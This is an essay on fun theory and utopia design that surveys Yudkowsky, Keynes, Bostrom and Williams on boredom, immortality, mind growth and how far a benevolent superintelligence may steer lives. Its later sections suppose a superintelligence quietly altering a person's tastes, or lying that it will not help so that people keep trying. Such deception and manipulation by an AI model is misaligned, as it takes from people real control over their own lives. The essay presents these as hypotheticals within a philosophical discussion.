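# Fun Theory and the Design of Utopias That Keep Challenge

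## What fun theory is and what problem it tries to solve

Fun theory is the study of what would make life worth living in a world that technology has greatly improved. The name comes from Eliezer Yudkowsky, an American writer on artificial intelligence and a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, who first used a version of it in 2002 and developed the subject in a series of essays in December 2008 and January 2009. "Fun" is a lighter word than the subject deserves. It covers more or less everything people find worth doing for its own sake, hard work and love included, and Yudkowsky, in *Fun Theory*, the page that gathers the essays, calls the result "a concrete theory of transhuman values". (A transhuman is a person whom technology has taken well past present human limits.)

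Fun theory starts with a future that has gone well, in which machines do everything better than people can, are benevolent, and meet every need. The question is what would be left for people to do, and whether it would be worth doing. People could still grow vegetables, climb mountains, bring up children, or learn Greek. The problem is that people now do many such things partly because something depends on them, and in the imagined future very little would.

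### Keynes and the end of the economic problem

This worry predates computers. In *Economic Possibilities for our Grandchildren*, the economist John Maynard Keynes (1930) predicted that his readers' descendants would have more leisure than they knew what to do with. He had presented the idea to a few small societies in 1928, including one at Winchester College, and published the essay in October 1930, when the slump made most people expect the opposite.

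Keynes based his argument mostly on compound interest. He calculated that capital growing by 2 percent a year would multiply seven and a half times in a century. Technical efficiency was also rising by more than 1 percent a year, and he concluded that by about 2030 the standard of life in "progressive countries" would be four to eight times as high as when he wrote. He distinguished absolute needs, which people feel whatever their neighbours have, from relative needs, which come from wanting to stand above the neighbours. Relative needs may be insatiable because they rise with the general standard of living. But because absolute needs can be satisfied, Keynes thought that without major wars or major population growth, humanity might solve its economic problem, or come within sight of solving it, within a hundred years.

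Keynes feared that the end of the struggle for subsistence would cause a general nervous breakdown. Evolution had fitted people for that struggle, and without it mankind would be "deprived of its traditional purpose". His evidence was the people who already had money and no duties: the wives of well-off men, who no longer had to cook and mend and could find nothing more amusing to do, and the idle rich, most of whom he thought had "failed disastrously". This is an impression of one class at one time, and Keynes expected people to manage better with practice. His best example is an old charwoman, whose epitaph for herself looked forward to doing "nothing for ever and ever". Her heaven had psalms and sweet music, but she would not join in the singing, and Keynes remarked that life there would be tolerable only for those who sang.

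In the medium term, Keynes wanted to share out the remaining work in three-hour shifts or a fifteen-hour week, because "the old Adam" in people would still need some work to do. In the long run, he hoped they would lose most of the habit of striving. He admired people who could enjoy a thing directly, and mocked the "purposive" man, who does not love his cat but only his cat's kittens, and in truth only the kittens' kittens. In Yudkowsky's forecast, a superintelligence would leave no useful work to share out. He also counts effort at something difficult among the goods of life, while Keynes saw it mainly as a leftover of scarcity.

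### Solved worlds and good places

A superintelligence is an AI that far exceeds the best humans at practically every intellectual task. Writers on fun theory mostly assume a well-meaning one, since boredom would hardly be a concern otherwise.

In *Deep Utopia*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2024) uses "solved world" for a world whose practical problems have been removed by technology and good government. People there live in a "post-instrumental" condition, in which human effort serves no practical purpose because machines do everything better. This goes well beyond Keynes, who thought people of leisure would be glad to do small jobs for themselves, since machines would do those jobs better too. Bostrom adds that human nature becomes fully malleable, so people might not need to study to know Greek or exercise to be fit.

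Malleable minds also allow a shortcut called wireheading, which means producing pleasure or a sense of meaning by acting directly on the brain. If a good life were only a matter of feeling good, wireheading would provide one, and fun theory would have no problem left to solve.

Yudkowsky instead wants a *eutopia*, from the Greek for "good place", where people would actually want to live, as opposed to a place an author has declared perfect. George Orwell, whom he often quotes, found the virtuous horses of *Gulliver's Travels* dreary and wrote that they, like other utopians, are "chiefly concerned with avoiding fuss". In the series essay *Eutopia is Scary*, Yudkowsky attributes the failure to authors' wish to comfort. He argues that they draw a safe world, whereas a better future would make a visitor from today uncomfortable *because* it was better. In *31 Laws of Fun* (2009), his closing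 summary of the series, he gives the example of Benjamin Franklin, who he says would be horrified by parts of the present even though they are improvements. A reader replied that Franklin might be horrified because parts of the present are horrifying. That seems right as far as it goes, since a visitor's shock is not evidence of progress, but it is not evidence against progress either.

### From the first web page to the 31 laws

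Yudkowsky (2002) published the first version of the theory as a single web page, *Singularity Fun Theory*. He wanted to calm several fears then common among transhumanists, people who favour using technology to go beyond human limits. (The Singularity is their name for the point at which minds smarter than human ones begin to shape events.) One fear was that a very intelligent mind would generalize so well that all problems would look like the same problem. Another was that a mind able to inspect itself completely would see only mechanical steps at the lowest level, and find them tedious. Both reflected a worry that people would run out of things to do over a million years.

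He dealt quickly with the mechanical steps. A mind that can redesign itself can exempt its lowest level from boredom. Human minds already work this way, since the visual cortex doesn't get bored with processing signals from the eye.

Yudkowsky used the Rubik's Cube to make the rest of his argument. For somebody who has never seen one, the cube is a deep problem, and working it out is fun. Solving another scrambled cube afterwards is relaxing but much less fun, and a solver who wants more has to invent a new game with it. A more intelligent mind gets bored with any given puzzle sooner, so a four-dimensional cube, which would be a new problem for a human, might bore it at once. But it can also grasp problems that no human can, and Yudkowsky argued that this gain is greater than the loss. People tire of puzzles that could occupy apes for years, yet they have far more to interest them than apes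 do. From this he guessed that "fun space" grows exponentially with a linear increase in intelligence. He admitted that he lacked the mathematics to show it, and his evidence is a single comparison, between apes and humans, made by humans. In *Artificial Fun*, Ziesche and Yampolskiy (2016) later adopted the idea of a fun space, which they treat as the space of potential non-boring activities, and asked which part of it each type of mind could reach.

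An endless supply of puzzles might not engage people emotionally, so Yudkowsky proposed tying drives to the problems. These would reward the steps along the way as well as the solution, much as the drive to eat rewards taste, smell and chewing, not just calories. His recipe was "emotional involvement in an ever-expanding space of genuinely novel problems". At the start of the page he claimed only that his account of fun was sufficient, but further down he called the recipe necessary and sufficient. The argument supports the weaker claim, which was enough for his aim of showing that the boredom problem has at least one solution a human can understand.

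Love is the awkward subject on the 2002 page. In a safe enough world, nobody ever saves a loved one's life, and perhaps nobody can do anything for a loved one that the loved one could not do alone. Yudkowsky suggested a multiplayer game, in which one might help a partner conquer a kingdom, as in EverQuest, an online role-playing game of the time. For the help to count, the partner must want the kingdom badly enough to be unhappy without it, so the designer has to allow some "managed unhappiness". That unhappiness might not seem real if the partner could switch it off. Yudkowsky was inclined to switch off the part of the mind that says "This is only real if it's unavoidable" instead.

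By 2009 he had become much warier of that move. In *31 Laws of Fun* he advises designers to consider changing the environment before altering minds, and then to prefer small alterations to big ones. This makes the problem much harder. If people keep their current emotions, including the suspicion that optional difficulties are fake, the difficulties in a eutopia must satisfy them despite that suspicion.

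The later essays replaced the 2002 page, which is now marked obsolete. "Prolegomena to a Theory of Fun", published on 17 December 2008, sets out their approach. According to the summary in *Seq Rerun Prolegomena to a Theory of Fun*, a discussion post on LessWrong, the forum that hosts the essays, Yudkowsky complains that people raise the question of eternal boredom and then leave it unanswered. When they try to picture a utopia, they imagine the moment they hear good news, such as that they no longer have to work, rather than an ordinary moment ten years later. They also fill it with activities they believe they should enjoy but don't. He argues that since human values have no supernatural source, people can reasonably try to work out what they want, and no outside authority has ruled that the future must not be fun.

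His main example of both mistakes is the Christian heaven. Streets of gold and an end to work sound good to an exhausted peasant, but would be less appealing after two months. Endless hymns sound dull from the start, though believers are supposed to like them. A commenter who had spent two years at a Bible college objected that the hymns belong to an earlier part of the Book of Revelation and that the Bible hardly describes heaven. That is a fair correction about scripture, but the example of Keynes's charwoman suggests that some people did picture heaven that way.

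The series ended in January 2009 with the laws, 31 pieces of advice for novelists and futurists. Some apply only to novelists. For example, Yudkowsky writes that a story needs pain, whether or not it would be good to abolish pain in reality. He leaves the "simultaneous solution of all these design requirements" as an exercise for the reader, and does not show that any one world could meet them all.

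### What the essays were for

Yudkowsky was answering the charge that much longer lives would lead to endless boredom. In his introduction to the series, which the contributor PeerInfinity copied to the LessWrong wiki, he complains that conservatives treat this prospect as "a knockdown argument" against longer lives, cryonics (freezing the dead in the hope of reviving them) and transhumanism altogether. Even if the charge is false, it does harm, because people who cannot imagine a future worth living in may not work for one. He replies by describing such a future in enough detail that boredom no longer seems inevitable. The future he describes has to be believable but need not be the best possible one.

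Yudkowsky uses the same material against theodicy, the attempt to explain why a good God permits evil. Defenders of God often say that hardship is necessary for freedom, responsibility and self-reliance. Yudkowsky accepts that these are goods but replies that the present world is badly designed even for producing them. This is a slightly odd position for an atheist, since he has to agree with those defenders that a life without any difficulty would be worse.

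The other large aim was to show that human values are too complicated to reduce to one quantity. *Fun Theory*, LessWrong's wiki entry on the subject, warns against maximizing a single element of what people want. Maximizing pleasure alone would produce a population of wireheads, blissful for eternity and pursuing nothing else. Yudkowsky concludes from this that a powerful AI with a goal picked at random would almost certainly turn the galaxy into something worthless, so its builders have to choose its goals precisely. The argument also applies to challenge. Difficulty is only one element of what people want, and a world that maximized it would fail for the same reason as the world of wireheads.

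Yudkowsky decides what belongs on the list by asking the reader, "On reflection, don't you think this is what you would actually want?" He recognizes no outside authority, so it is hard to see what else he could appeal to. But readers may disagree on reflection, and if someone thinks it over carefully and still asks for the wire, this test can't show that they are mistaken.

### Better problems, or none

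Critics of utopia usually have in mind a world without problems, rather than one that handles its problems better than ours does. Yudkowsky shares their objection to a problem-free world. He points out that making a video game easier does not always improve it, and he wants designers to clear out "low-quality drudgery to make way for high-quality challenge" instead of eliminating work. For example, people might no longer have to do laundry but could still take on the challenge of playing the violin.

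That line is easy to maintain with ordinary technology. A washing machine cleans clothes without affecting how its owner plays the violin. A superintelligence could play the violin better than the owner or, if Bostrom is right about malleable minds, give the owner the skill overnight. Once it exists, every remaining problem is there because somebody decided to leave it. Bostrom's solved world and Yudkowsky's eutopia may then have exactly the same machines and differ only in what those machines don't do.

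People now discuss this as a practical matter. In *Human Life in a Post AGI World*, the economist Tyler Cowen calls rebuilding every institution for life after artificial general intelligence (AI that matches human ability in every area) "the most ambitious task humanity has ever undertaken". In *ChatGPT and the Meaning of Life*, the philosopher Harvey Lederman asks what would give life meaning if AI did everything better than we do. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson, who published the piece, called the question "extremely familiar" by now in his introduction.

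The designer of a eutopia has to decide which difficulties to keep and how to stop them from going stale. The designer also has to decide how far the superintelligence may steer a particular life, and which failures, dangers and temptations it should leave in people's way. Once nobody's work has a practical use, people will need other purposes, which the philosopher Bernard Suits thought games could provide. They will also want status, love and perhaps a choice of societies to live in. The designer can test the plan by describing an ordinary day in it, and by watching how people behave now when machines outdo them. The whole project could fail if, as one objection holds, a challenge that somebody has supplied on purpose is no longer a challenge.

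## Choosing which difficulties to keep and keeping them new

Modern computer games are full of effortful tasks that their makers put there on purpose, yet people who imagine a future without work often expect games to fill the time. In the essay on his law about drudgery and challenge, Yudkowsky imagines what would happen if people treated that effort as a defect and tried to remove it.

In his story, machines do every job and people play computer games instead. Some of the games are hard, so somebody writes a program that takes over whenever the player gets stuck or bored. Now one programmer works to make the game harder and another works to make it easier, which seems wasteful. Making the game easy from the start would be simpler, and would also give players more gold and experience points per hour. The final improvement is a screen showing the words "YOU WIN", which the player, or perhaps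 a robot in the player's place, looks at forever.

The mistake in the story is the assumption that players want the gold. One reader recoiled at the idea and wrote that a game is most fun just after getting good enough to beat something that used to be too hard. So effort can make a game more fun, but it doesn't always. Another reader had given up World of Warcraft, an online role-playing game, partly because its supposed progress had lost its appeal.

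Some goals can't fill a long life because people can reach them and be done. In Yudkowsky's example, a researcher has spent twenty years looking for a cure for cancer, learning a great deal and making friends, when an alien superintelligence offers a finished cure for thirty dollars. The researcher should take it, because even one patient's suffering outweighs the pleasure of the search. The goal is a world in which nobody has cancer, and Yudkowsky calls this a value over three-dimensional states because it concerns the world at a particular moment. He thinks people also value four-dimensional states, meaning whole stretches of history, and that a very long life needs goals of this second sort. For example, a button marked "Win" could produce the same result as running a race, but the race's value depends on real opponents, a real chance of losing, and the runner's own legs and willpower.

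A reader objected that memories are physical, so the final state of the world already contains the runner's memory of the race, and all the value could lie in that state rather than in the history. But if minds are malleable, a machine could write the memory of a race straight into a brain, leaving the runner in the same state as if the race had happened. Anyone who thinks the implanted memory is worth less is valuing the history. The two worlds might still differ somewhere, perhaps in the wear on the track, but that difference isn't why people run. Also, if only final memories counted, a happy childhood that the adult no longer remembered would have been worth nothing.

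Someone who would be content with implanted memories doesn't need a designer to keep any difficulties. Yudkowsky has no proof that this person is wrong, and says only that he does not wish to become a more passive thing himself.

For everyone else, his rule is to remove low-quality work to make room for high-quality work. A furniture maker, for example, keeps accounts, chases late payers, breathes in dust, sands drawer fronts, cuts joints and designs chairs. The dust damages her lungs, so removing it is like curing cancer, and machines should simply do it. Keeping accounts and chasing late payers can go too, because she would never miss them. Designing a chair for a customer with a bad back should stay, because each customer brings a new problem.

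Sanding is harder to classify as challenge or drudgery. An apprentice learns from it how different woods behave, but by the thousandth drawer front there is nothing left to learn. A designer can't draw up a fixed list of tasks to abolish, because the same task may challenge one person and be drudgery for another, and it may become drudgery as a person improves. The hours saved also have to go to something harder. If machines took over the sanding and then the joints and the chairs as well, the workshop would end up like the game, with no challenge left.

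One reader defined work as anything you would rather have someone else do for you, and concluded that we should get rid of all of it. This reader and Yudkowsky disagree mostly about what "work" means. The furniture maker would not want someone else to do the designing, so designing doesn't count as work under the reader's definition.

### How a mind uses up its challenges

Yudkowsky's favourite example of a failed future also involves furniture. *Complex Novelty* (Yudkowsky, 2008) quotes a passage from Greg Egan's novel *Permutation City* about Peer, a man who lives as a computer program. Peer has made 162,329 table legs and can imagine nothing more satisfying than reaching 200,000. Earlier in his life he did original work in group theory (the mathematics of symmetry), wrote more than three hundred comic operas, and spent sixty-seven years studying the brain. Yudkowsky finds the passage "utterly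 horrifying". He might carve one leg if he could learn something from it, but he would learn nothing new from the 162,329th. A reader asked whether he wouldn't make at least four, to have a table. Although Peer has made far more than four, the point is reasonable, because people do enjoy making things without learning from them.

Yudkowsky thinks Peer's career shows that the interesting things have run out. Another reader thought that Peer's exoself, the software that manages his mind, was picking his tasks at random. In the quoted passage, only the timing of the changes is random. But the passage doesn't show that Peer had run out of better things to do, so his career is weak evidence about whether a long-lived mind would exhaust its challenges.

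To answer that question, Yudkowsky starts with the idea that a fun problem must lie between the trivial and the impossible for the mind that faces it. Solving one problem uses up some of the fun in others that contain the same lesson, as with the second scrambled cube. Boredom then depends on how quickly new patterns come within reach compared with how quickly the mind absorbs them.

Learning makes some problems too easy, but it also brings others within reach, because some insights depend on earlier ones. For example, group theory is easier to invent for somebody who has solved a Rubik's Cube. Yudkowsky argued in 2002 that a better brain has both effects on a larger scale. He notes that Egan seems to believe instead that humans can understand anything understandable. If Egan is right, a smarter mind only solves the same problems sooner.

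Suppose that a mind of size N can learn N² different patterns. Yudkowsky calls this growth rate "ridiculously tiny", and it is far below the exponential growth he guessed at in *Singularity Fun Theory*. In this invented example, a mind of size 100 has 10,000 patterns to learn. If it learns ten a year, it finishes after 1,000 years.

Suppose a second mind starts out the same but grows by one unit a year, and its learning speed rises in proportion to its size. After 1,000 years its size is 1,100, and it has learned about 60,000 of the 1,210,000 patterns it can reach. The share it has learned always stays below 5 percent, so it never runs out of new patterns to learn as long as it can keep growing. A third mind grows the same way, but its learning speed rises with the square of its size.

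| Mind | Patterns within reach after 1,000 years | Patterns learned by then | When it runs out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed size | 10,000 | 10,000 | Year 1,000 |
| Growing, speed proportional to size | 1,210,000 | about 60,000 | Never |
| Growing, speed proportional to size squared | 1,210,000 | about 443,000 | About year 2,900 |

The third mind is always as clever as the second and has as much to learn, but it still ends up bored. Greater intelligence helps only if it opens up new patterns faster than it uses up old ones, which Yudkowsky is betting it does.

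In *31 Laws of Fun*, he also wants people to get smarter fast enough to make sense of their accumulated experience, but not so fast that they can't absorb the new intelligence. He expects some sadness, because people would have to leave each level having explored only a tiny part of it.

The deep patterns might run out first and leave only shallow ones. Yudkowsky pictures a future mathematician whose remaining thrill is to discover that 845 times 109 is 92,105. His evidence against this comes from the Busy Beaver numbers. Each one is the largest number of steps taken by any Turing machine (a very simple idealised computer) that has a given number of internal states and eventually stops. By 2008 mathematicians had proved the values for one to four states, which are 1, 6, 21 and 107. They believed the value for five was 47,176,870 and have since proved it. No single procedure can compute the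 whole series, which suggests to Yudkowsky an endless sequence of insights that nobody could reduce to earlier ones. He calls this suggestive rather than conclusive, and grants that a reader could accept it all and still not look forward to an eternity of studying slightly larger Turing machines.

A reader raised a more practical difficulty. If people learned to copy insights from one brain to another, a discovery would have to be new to everybody before it felt like one, so billions of people would share a single supply of possible discoveries.

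Ziesche and Yampolskiy tried to make the question about supply exact. They represent each mind and each piece of information as a string of digits, and define a function that is true when processing the information is fun for the mind. The mind must be able to turn the information into knowledge, and either the knowledge must be new to it ("novelty fun") or the mind must enjoy the processing regardless ("process fun"). Cleaning the dishes provides neither kind of fun. A biologist who finds a new species of beetle by her usual methods has novelty fun. Euler had process fun when he found a new proof that there are infinitely many prime numbers, a result he already knew and that Euclid had proved some two thousand years before.

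On this account, a mind has an endless supply of fun if the function is true for infinitely many pieces of information. Ziesche and Yampolskiy can't prove that any human mind has such a supply, because an infinite number of facts might include only a finite number of enjoyable ones. Their definition is also flawed because, read literally, it counts every new piece of knowledge as fun, even the answer to Yudkowsky's multiplication problem, although they acknowledge elsewhere that many novelties are boring. They expect that enhanced minds may run short of process fun as old challenges become easy, and that novelty fun will make up for it. That is reassuring only if the novelties are more enjoyable than the answer to a multiplication problem.

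### How fast a life can keep improving

People may also get used to good things even when those things keep coming. *Continuous Improvement* (Yudkowsky, 2009) cites early studies in which lottery winners, some months or years later, were not significantly happier than the average person. Six months after an accident, people with severed spinal cords were about 0.75 standard deviations less happy than control groups, but they had adjusted much better than they expected to. Psychologists call this adaptation the hedonic treadmill. Yudkowsky is wary of simply deleting it, so he asks whether life could improve faster than people adapt to it.

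He supposes that the value of a life grows with the cube of brain size, and that people insist on a 2 percent improvement every year. At that rate, value multiplies by a thousand about every 350 years, which requires a brain ten times as big. The observable universe has around 10⁸⁰ atoms, so a brain that started at one atom could grow tenfold eighty times, giving a life of about 28,000 years. A human brain already contains roughly 10²⁶ atoms, so 19,000 years would be a more realistic figure.

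Life is so short because the growth is a percentage. If people could accept a fixed amount of growth each year, as the second mind in the table does, Yudkowsky thinks they could last until the end of the universe in many versions of cosmology, and even keep having children. A steadily growing population of steadily growing brains needs resources that increase with the square of time, and he thought that expansion at the speed of light would supply more than that. A reader pointed out that, as physicists now understand gravity, the information that fits inside a sphere depends on its surface area rather than its volume, so the supply would also grow with the square of time, which is just enough.

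Unfortunately, there is some reason to think people would demand that life improve by a percentage rather than a fixed amount. According to Weber's law, people notice a change in a stimulus only if it is big enough relative to the original stimulus. As life got better, an improvement of fixed size would eventually be too small to feel.

An easier approach would be to have the brain record pleasure as a number and then keep increasing the number. Yudkowsky calculates that a standard 64-bit format would allow almost 7,500 years of improvement at 10 percent a year. He doesn't know whether a bigger number would be a bigger pleasure, and a reader remarked that the idea looked like wireheading under another name.

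### Williams on the tedium of immortality

The philosopher Bernard Williams believed that anybody who lived long enough would eventually become bored with life, and that people should therefore be glad to be mortal. His 1973 paper "The Makropulos Case" takes its name from a Janáček opera about Elina Makropulos, a singer who drinks an elixir that lets her live for 300 years. She loses all interest in life and refuses a second dose.

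Gorman (2016), in *Williams and the Desirability of Body-Bound Immortality Revisited*, reconstructs the argument, which depends on a distinction between two kinds of desire. A person has *conditional* desires on the assumption of being alive, such as the desire to eat when hungry. *Categorical* desires, such as the desire to care for one's child or to travel the world, give a person a reason to be alive. Suppose that each categorical desire takes a finite time to exhaust, and that a person could pursue only finitely many of them. Then anyone who lives forever will eventually have none left, fall into a permanent and intolerable boredom, and have no reason to go on living.

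Desires that stay the same run out, so a person who lives forever would need new ones. But Williams also required that this person remain the same person, with future interests that connect to present ones. If the desires change too much, the future holds nothing that the present person cares about.

Aaron Smuts replied that people's desires already change gradually, with each set overlapping the last, without ruining an ordinary life. John Martin Fischer asked why an endless life should have to be absorbing at every moment when a mortal one doesn't. Gorman thinks both make Williams's argument too easy to refute. Williams was worried about having no projects left at all, not about occasional boredom.

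*Immortality and Boredom* (Fischer and Mitchell-Yellin, 2014) distinguishes several kinds of immortality and boredom, and argues that immortality need not be boring on various combinations of the two. *Is Immortality Desirable?* (1000-Word Philosophy, 2020) offers another reply, that some categorical desires may be inexhaustible. A scientist who wants to know how the universe works might never finish, and the desires for love, friendship and self-improvement may be inexhaustible too.

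Complex novelty challenges the premise that the number of desires is finite. Williams may well be right about a mind of fixed size, as in the first row of the table. A growing mind can avoid running out of desires, but it may not meet his requirement about identity, because a being the size of a galaxy might want nothing that its original self wants today. Yudkowsky's answer resembles Smuts's. Yudkowsky can't imagine himself at that size, but he wants to live one more day and expects to want the same tomorrow, and each later self will be able to see a century or so ahead.

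This is a good answer to somebody who asks why they should go on today, but it can't guarantee that the chain never breaks. Gorman concludes that living forever might suit people with an unusual psychology, but that nobody should bet on being one of them. The bet is less alarming if people can make it in stages, as with Elina's elixir, each dose of which lasted 300 years.

### Tea, table legs and the edited mind

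The most demanding way to avoid boredom is to seek ever more complex novelty. A more modest way is to rely on pleasures that renew themselves. According to a summary on the philosophy blog Against Professional Philosophy (2020), Fischer argued in 1994 that some pleasures can be repeated endlessly if they are suitably spaced out. Fischer and Mitchell-Yellin discuss pleasures including good food, beautiful music, great art and sex. Bostrom's example is a daily cup of tea, which can still be welcome the ten-thousandth time even though nobody expects to learn anything from it.

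Renewable pleasures such as tea don't require a bigger brain or a galaxy. In Williams's terms, though, the desire for tea looks conditional, because people want it if they are going to be alive anyway, and few would stay alive for it. Renewable pleasures might therefore make a very long life pleasant without giving anyone a reason to continue it. But they also make the supply of new things last longer. If the first mind in the table learned one pattern a year instead of ten and spent the rest of its time on tea and old friends, its 10,000 patterns would last for 10,000 years.

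The remaining option is to edit boredom out of the mind. Ziesche and Yampolskiy mention the philosopher David Pearce, who envisages technology that would make boredom "neurochemically impossible", and observe that even uninterrupted dishwashing would then be continuous fun. Bostrom separates the feeling of boredom, which technology could remove, from the question of whether a life is interesting. Peer doesn't feel bored with his table legs, but if interestingness is more than a feeling, a life spent on them may still be uninteresting.

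*In Praise of Boredom* (Yudkowsky, 2009) puts boredom beside sympathy and consciousness as the human qualities whose loss would cost the future most of its value. Yudkowsky wants novelty in games and projects, which lie between basic activities like breathing and very general ones like changing one's beliefs in response to evidence. Breathing shouldn't become boring, because it is unavoidable and supports everything else. Neither should the very general activities, because they cover an immense variety of cases. But playing the same level of Super Mario Brothers forever should be boring, even if the pixels are a slightly different colour each time.

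Yudkowsky argues that an intelligent being wouldn't need anything like boredom in order to try new things. An AI that wanted only paperclips would look for better ways to make them as long as the search was worthwhile, and would then use the best method over and over. Aliens without boredom might spend all their time on the most exciting level of the most exciting video game ever found. So if people removed their own boredom, their intelligence wouldn't necessarily restore variety.

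A reader asked whether this was the human idea of boredom or just Yudkowsky's, since plenty of people are happy to keep winning in the same way year after year. Another contrasted people who can play Mario Kart thousands of times with people who must have the newest Final Fantasy, and asked how the two groups should share resources if the second group's fun keeps requiring more of them. These are fair complaints, and a good world should have room for both groups. But Peer differs from people who simply like repetition, because he modified himself to like table legs, and as Yudkowsky says, he might as well have chosen tic-tac-toe. Still, Peer is happy, so this doesn't settle the matter. One reader was more horrified by the idea of proving useless theorems for eternity than by Peer's table legs.

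The practical case against editing is stronger, because an edit can remove the wish to reverse it. In *Changing Emotions* (2009), Yudkowsky warns that after a wrong shift "you won't want to change back". Someone who gets bored after a century of drinking tea can do something else, but if they had removed their capacity for boredom, they would never feel bored enough to stop or to undo the edit.

Editing is also harder than it sounds. Yudkowsky's main example is a man who wants to spend a week as a woman. Even a new body would require new maps of sensation and movement in the brain. If the rest of the brain changed too, the man's memories would record activity in circuits that no longer existed in their old form. Yudkowsky concludes that the man could remain himself only with a more complicated brain than any human has had, one that could work in both modes. A transgender reader objected that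 Yudkowsky had assumed gendered behaviour is wired into the brain at birth, which nobody has shown. If she is right, this change would take less rewiring than he thought, but bigger changes would still raise the problem with memories.

Yudkowsky's rule is to change environments before minds, but it doesn't forbid changing minds. He assumes that nobody wants to still want chocolate-chip cookies when the last sun grows cold, so emotions will have to change eventually. He also makes an immediate exception for happiness. Some twin studies suggest that up to 80 percent of the variation in happiness is genetic, and that people drift back to a set level whatever happens to them. If better surroundings can't raise that level, he would delete the mechanism "without a qualm". A reader with a low level objected that it was the source of their ideas and their urge to create.

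The rule is in tension with complex novelty, because endless growth would change a mind about as much as anything could. But the growth needn't start soon. Yudkowsky asks how long a person would have to stay human to learn every distinct lesson from human history, including all its science, stories, games and relationships, and he doubts that a single human brain could hold them all. An unaltered person would therefore have a great deal to do before needing a larger brain. The growth could then happen in small steps, and people could judge each one with their capacity for boredom intact.

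## Limiting how far a superintelligence steers each life

A furniture maker could keep all her interesting work and still have no influence on how it turns out. Suppose a superintelligence foresees that a customer will dislike her next chair and quietly changes his taste. She puts the usual effort into the design, but he would have liked any chair she made. So the designer of a utopia who leaves difficulties in the world must also limit what the superintelligence does about them.

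Yudkowsky's main essay on this limit is *Free to Optimize*. He uses "optimizing" to mean steering, or choosing actions so that the future turns out as one prefers. Someone who helps you also steers your future, in roughly the direction you were already taking it. Human helpers can't foresee very much, so they leave most of your life for you to steer, but a superintelligence might foresee so much that it leaves you nothing to steer.

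### Two ways that help can do harm

Yudkowsky thinks strong help can do two kinds of harm. It can cut the link between a person's choices and what happens, as with the chair, and it can make people stop trying if they believe help will always arrive. He compares this to growing up with a hundred million dollars in a trust fund. There is still plenty to do, but none of it is necessary, and the motives that remain may be too weak. He offers this as an everyday observation about some rich children and adds that others turn out fine.

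People stop trying only if they expect help, so a superintelligence could pretend that it won't help and then step in when things go badly. Yudkowsky remarks that this didn't work well for Alan Greenspan and Ben Bernanke, who ran the US central bank while investors came to count on it for rescue, though a superintelligence could presumably lie more convincingly. His main objection is that people want to steer their own lives, not just believe that they do. Similarly, someone in love wants the other person to be real, not a convincing puppet.

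The philosopher Toby Ord asked whether Yudkowsky meant that two people in identical brain states could have different amounts of fun. Yudkowsky said yes, because fun theory is about what is worth having, and a theory about brain states alone would recommend wireheading.

Another remedy would be to edit people so that they keep trying even when they know help is coming, but here too Yudkowsky would rather change the environment first.

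### The million-dollar example

Yudkowsky explains the broken link between choices and outcomes with an example. An AI's goal is for a woman to have at least $1,000,000. It predicts that she will earn $999,750 if it leaves her alone, so it gives her $250. She works as she would have anyway and ends up with exactly $1,000,000.

By simple addition, she earned 99.975 percent of the money herself, but her work made no difference to how much she ended up with. If she had been going to do nothing, the AI would have foreseen that too and given her the full $1,000,000.

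Another AI might give her $1,000,000 outright and leave her to earn the rest, for a total of $1,999,750. Its gift is four thousand times as large, but every dollar she earns now adds a dollar to her total. Yudkowsky also imagines an AI that gives her the same $1,000,000 to bring her total to exactly $1,999,750. If she were going to earn less, it would give her more.

| The AI's policy | If she works | If she does nothing | What her work adds |
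|---|---|---|---|
| Top her up to $1,000,000 | $1,000,000 | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| Give her $250, whatever she does | $1,000,000 | $250 | $999,750 |
| Give her $1,000,000, whatever she does | $1,999,750 | $1,000,000 | $999,750 |
| Make sure she has exactly $1,999,750 | $1,999,750 | $1,999,750 | $0 |

If she works, she receives $250 under either of the first two policies and $1,000,000 under either of the last two. So she can't tell from her bank balance whether her work mattered, because that depends on what the AI would have done if she had behaved differently.

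The top-up resembles a welfare benefit that shrinks by a dollar for every dollar earned. Working makes no difference to a person's total unless she earns more than the floor. A woman who could earn $1,200,000 would get no top-up and keep the whole amount. But the people the AI is trying to help are those who couldn't reach the floor even with their best efforts, and they lose all control over their total.

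The flat gift fixes this, but it may make the other harm worse, because a woman who already has $1,000,000 has less reason to work, even though her work now counts in full. A designer can't avoid both harms just by making gifts unconditional. The gifts also have to be small enough, or the remaining goals attractive enough, that people still want to try.

Some people would say that the woman's work mattered even under the top-up. The AI has already given her $250 and left, so if she stops working now, she will have only $250. Yudkowsky traces this disagreement to Newcomb's problem, a puzzle in decision theory. An extremely good predictor shows you two boxes. The first contains $1,000. The second contains $1,000,000 if the predictor foresaw that you would take only that box, and nothing if it foresaw that you would take both. Some people take both boxes because the predictor has already filled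 them and nothing they do can change the contents. Others, including Yudkowsky, take only the second box because people who do so find $1,000,000 in it.

Someone who takes both boxes will treat the $250 as fixed and conclude that the woman's income is up to her. Someone who takes one box will reason that if she had been going to be idle, the AI would have foreseen it and given her $1,000,000. This dispute is hard to settle, but a designer may not need to, because it arises only if the AI helps once and leaves. If the AI stays and tops her up every year, she can stop working this year and watch the money arrive, so both sides would agree that her work adds nothing.

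Yudkowsky points out that his view has the awkward consequence that the woman must care how the AI reached its decision as well as what it did. She could welcome $250 from an AI that gives everybody $250, but not from one that had calculated that the money would steer her to the outcome it had chosen. This seems odd coming from people who take one box in Newcomb's problem because they care only about what works. He replies that whether only results should matter depends on the task. Nobody should care who cures cancer, he argues, but people do care who runs their lives, and a well-meaning AI has to respect that even if it makes helping harder.

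One reader suggested saying more simply that the woman cares what the AI would have done if she had worked more or less hard. Another added that the difference in outcome should be proportional to the difference in effort. These suggestions remove most of the oddity. What an AI would do in other circumstances is a fact about its policy, which its designers could write down and others could check.

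A third reader thought the top-up left her choice intact, because she could still choose between earning a fortune and receiving one. These are very different lives if the history of a life matters as well as its final state, as Yudkowsky argued about running a race. That is a good point, but the top-up still changes what she is working for, because she would get the money anyway and can only work in order to have earned it.

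People may also dislike being steered for a reason that wouldn't apply to a benevolent AI. One reader suggested that the dislike evolved because most of those who tried to steer our ancestors were selfish, and anybody who didn't resist ended up working for them. If so, people might lose the dislike after being steered kindly for a long time. But wanting to run your own life isn't a mistake just because the desire evolved as self-defence, and people may still want to once they know where the desire came from.

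### Better rules and no exceptions

Yudkowsky found his solution in the usual reason courts follow earlier decisions, which is predictability. People can sign contracts and make plans only if they know how the courts will treat them, so the law's job is to provide "a predictable environment in which people can optimize their own futures". He had previously assumed that courts follow earlier decisions out of respect for the past, which seemed silly to him because later judges know more. A reader pointed out that the economist Friedrich Hayek had made the argument about predictability long before.

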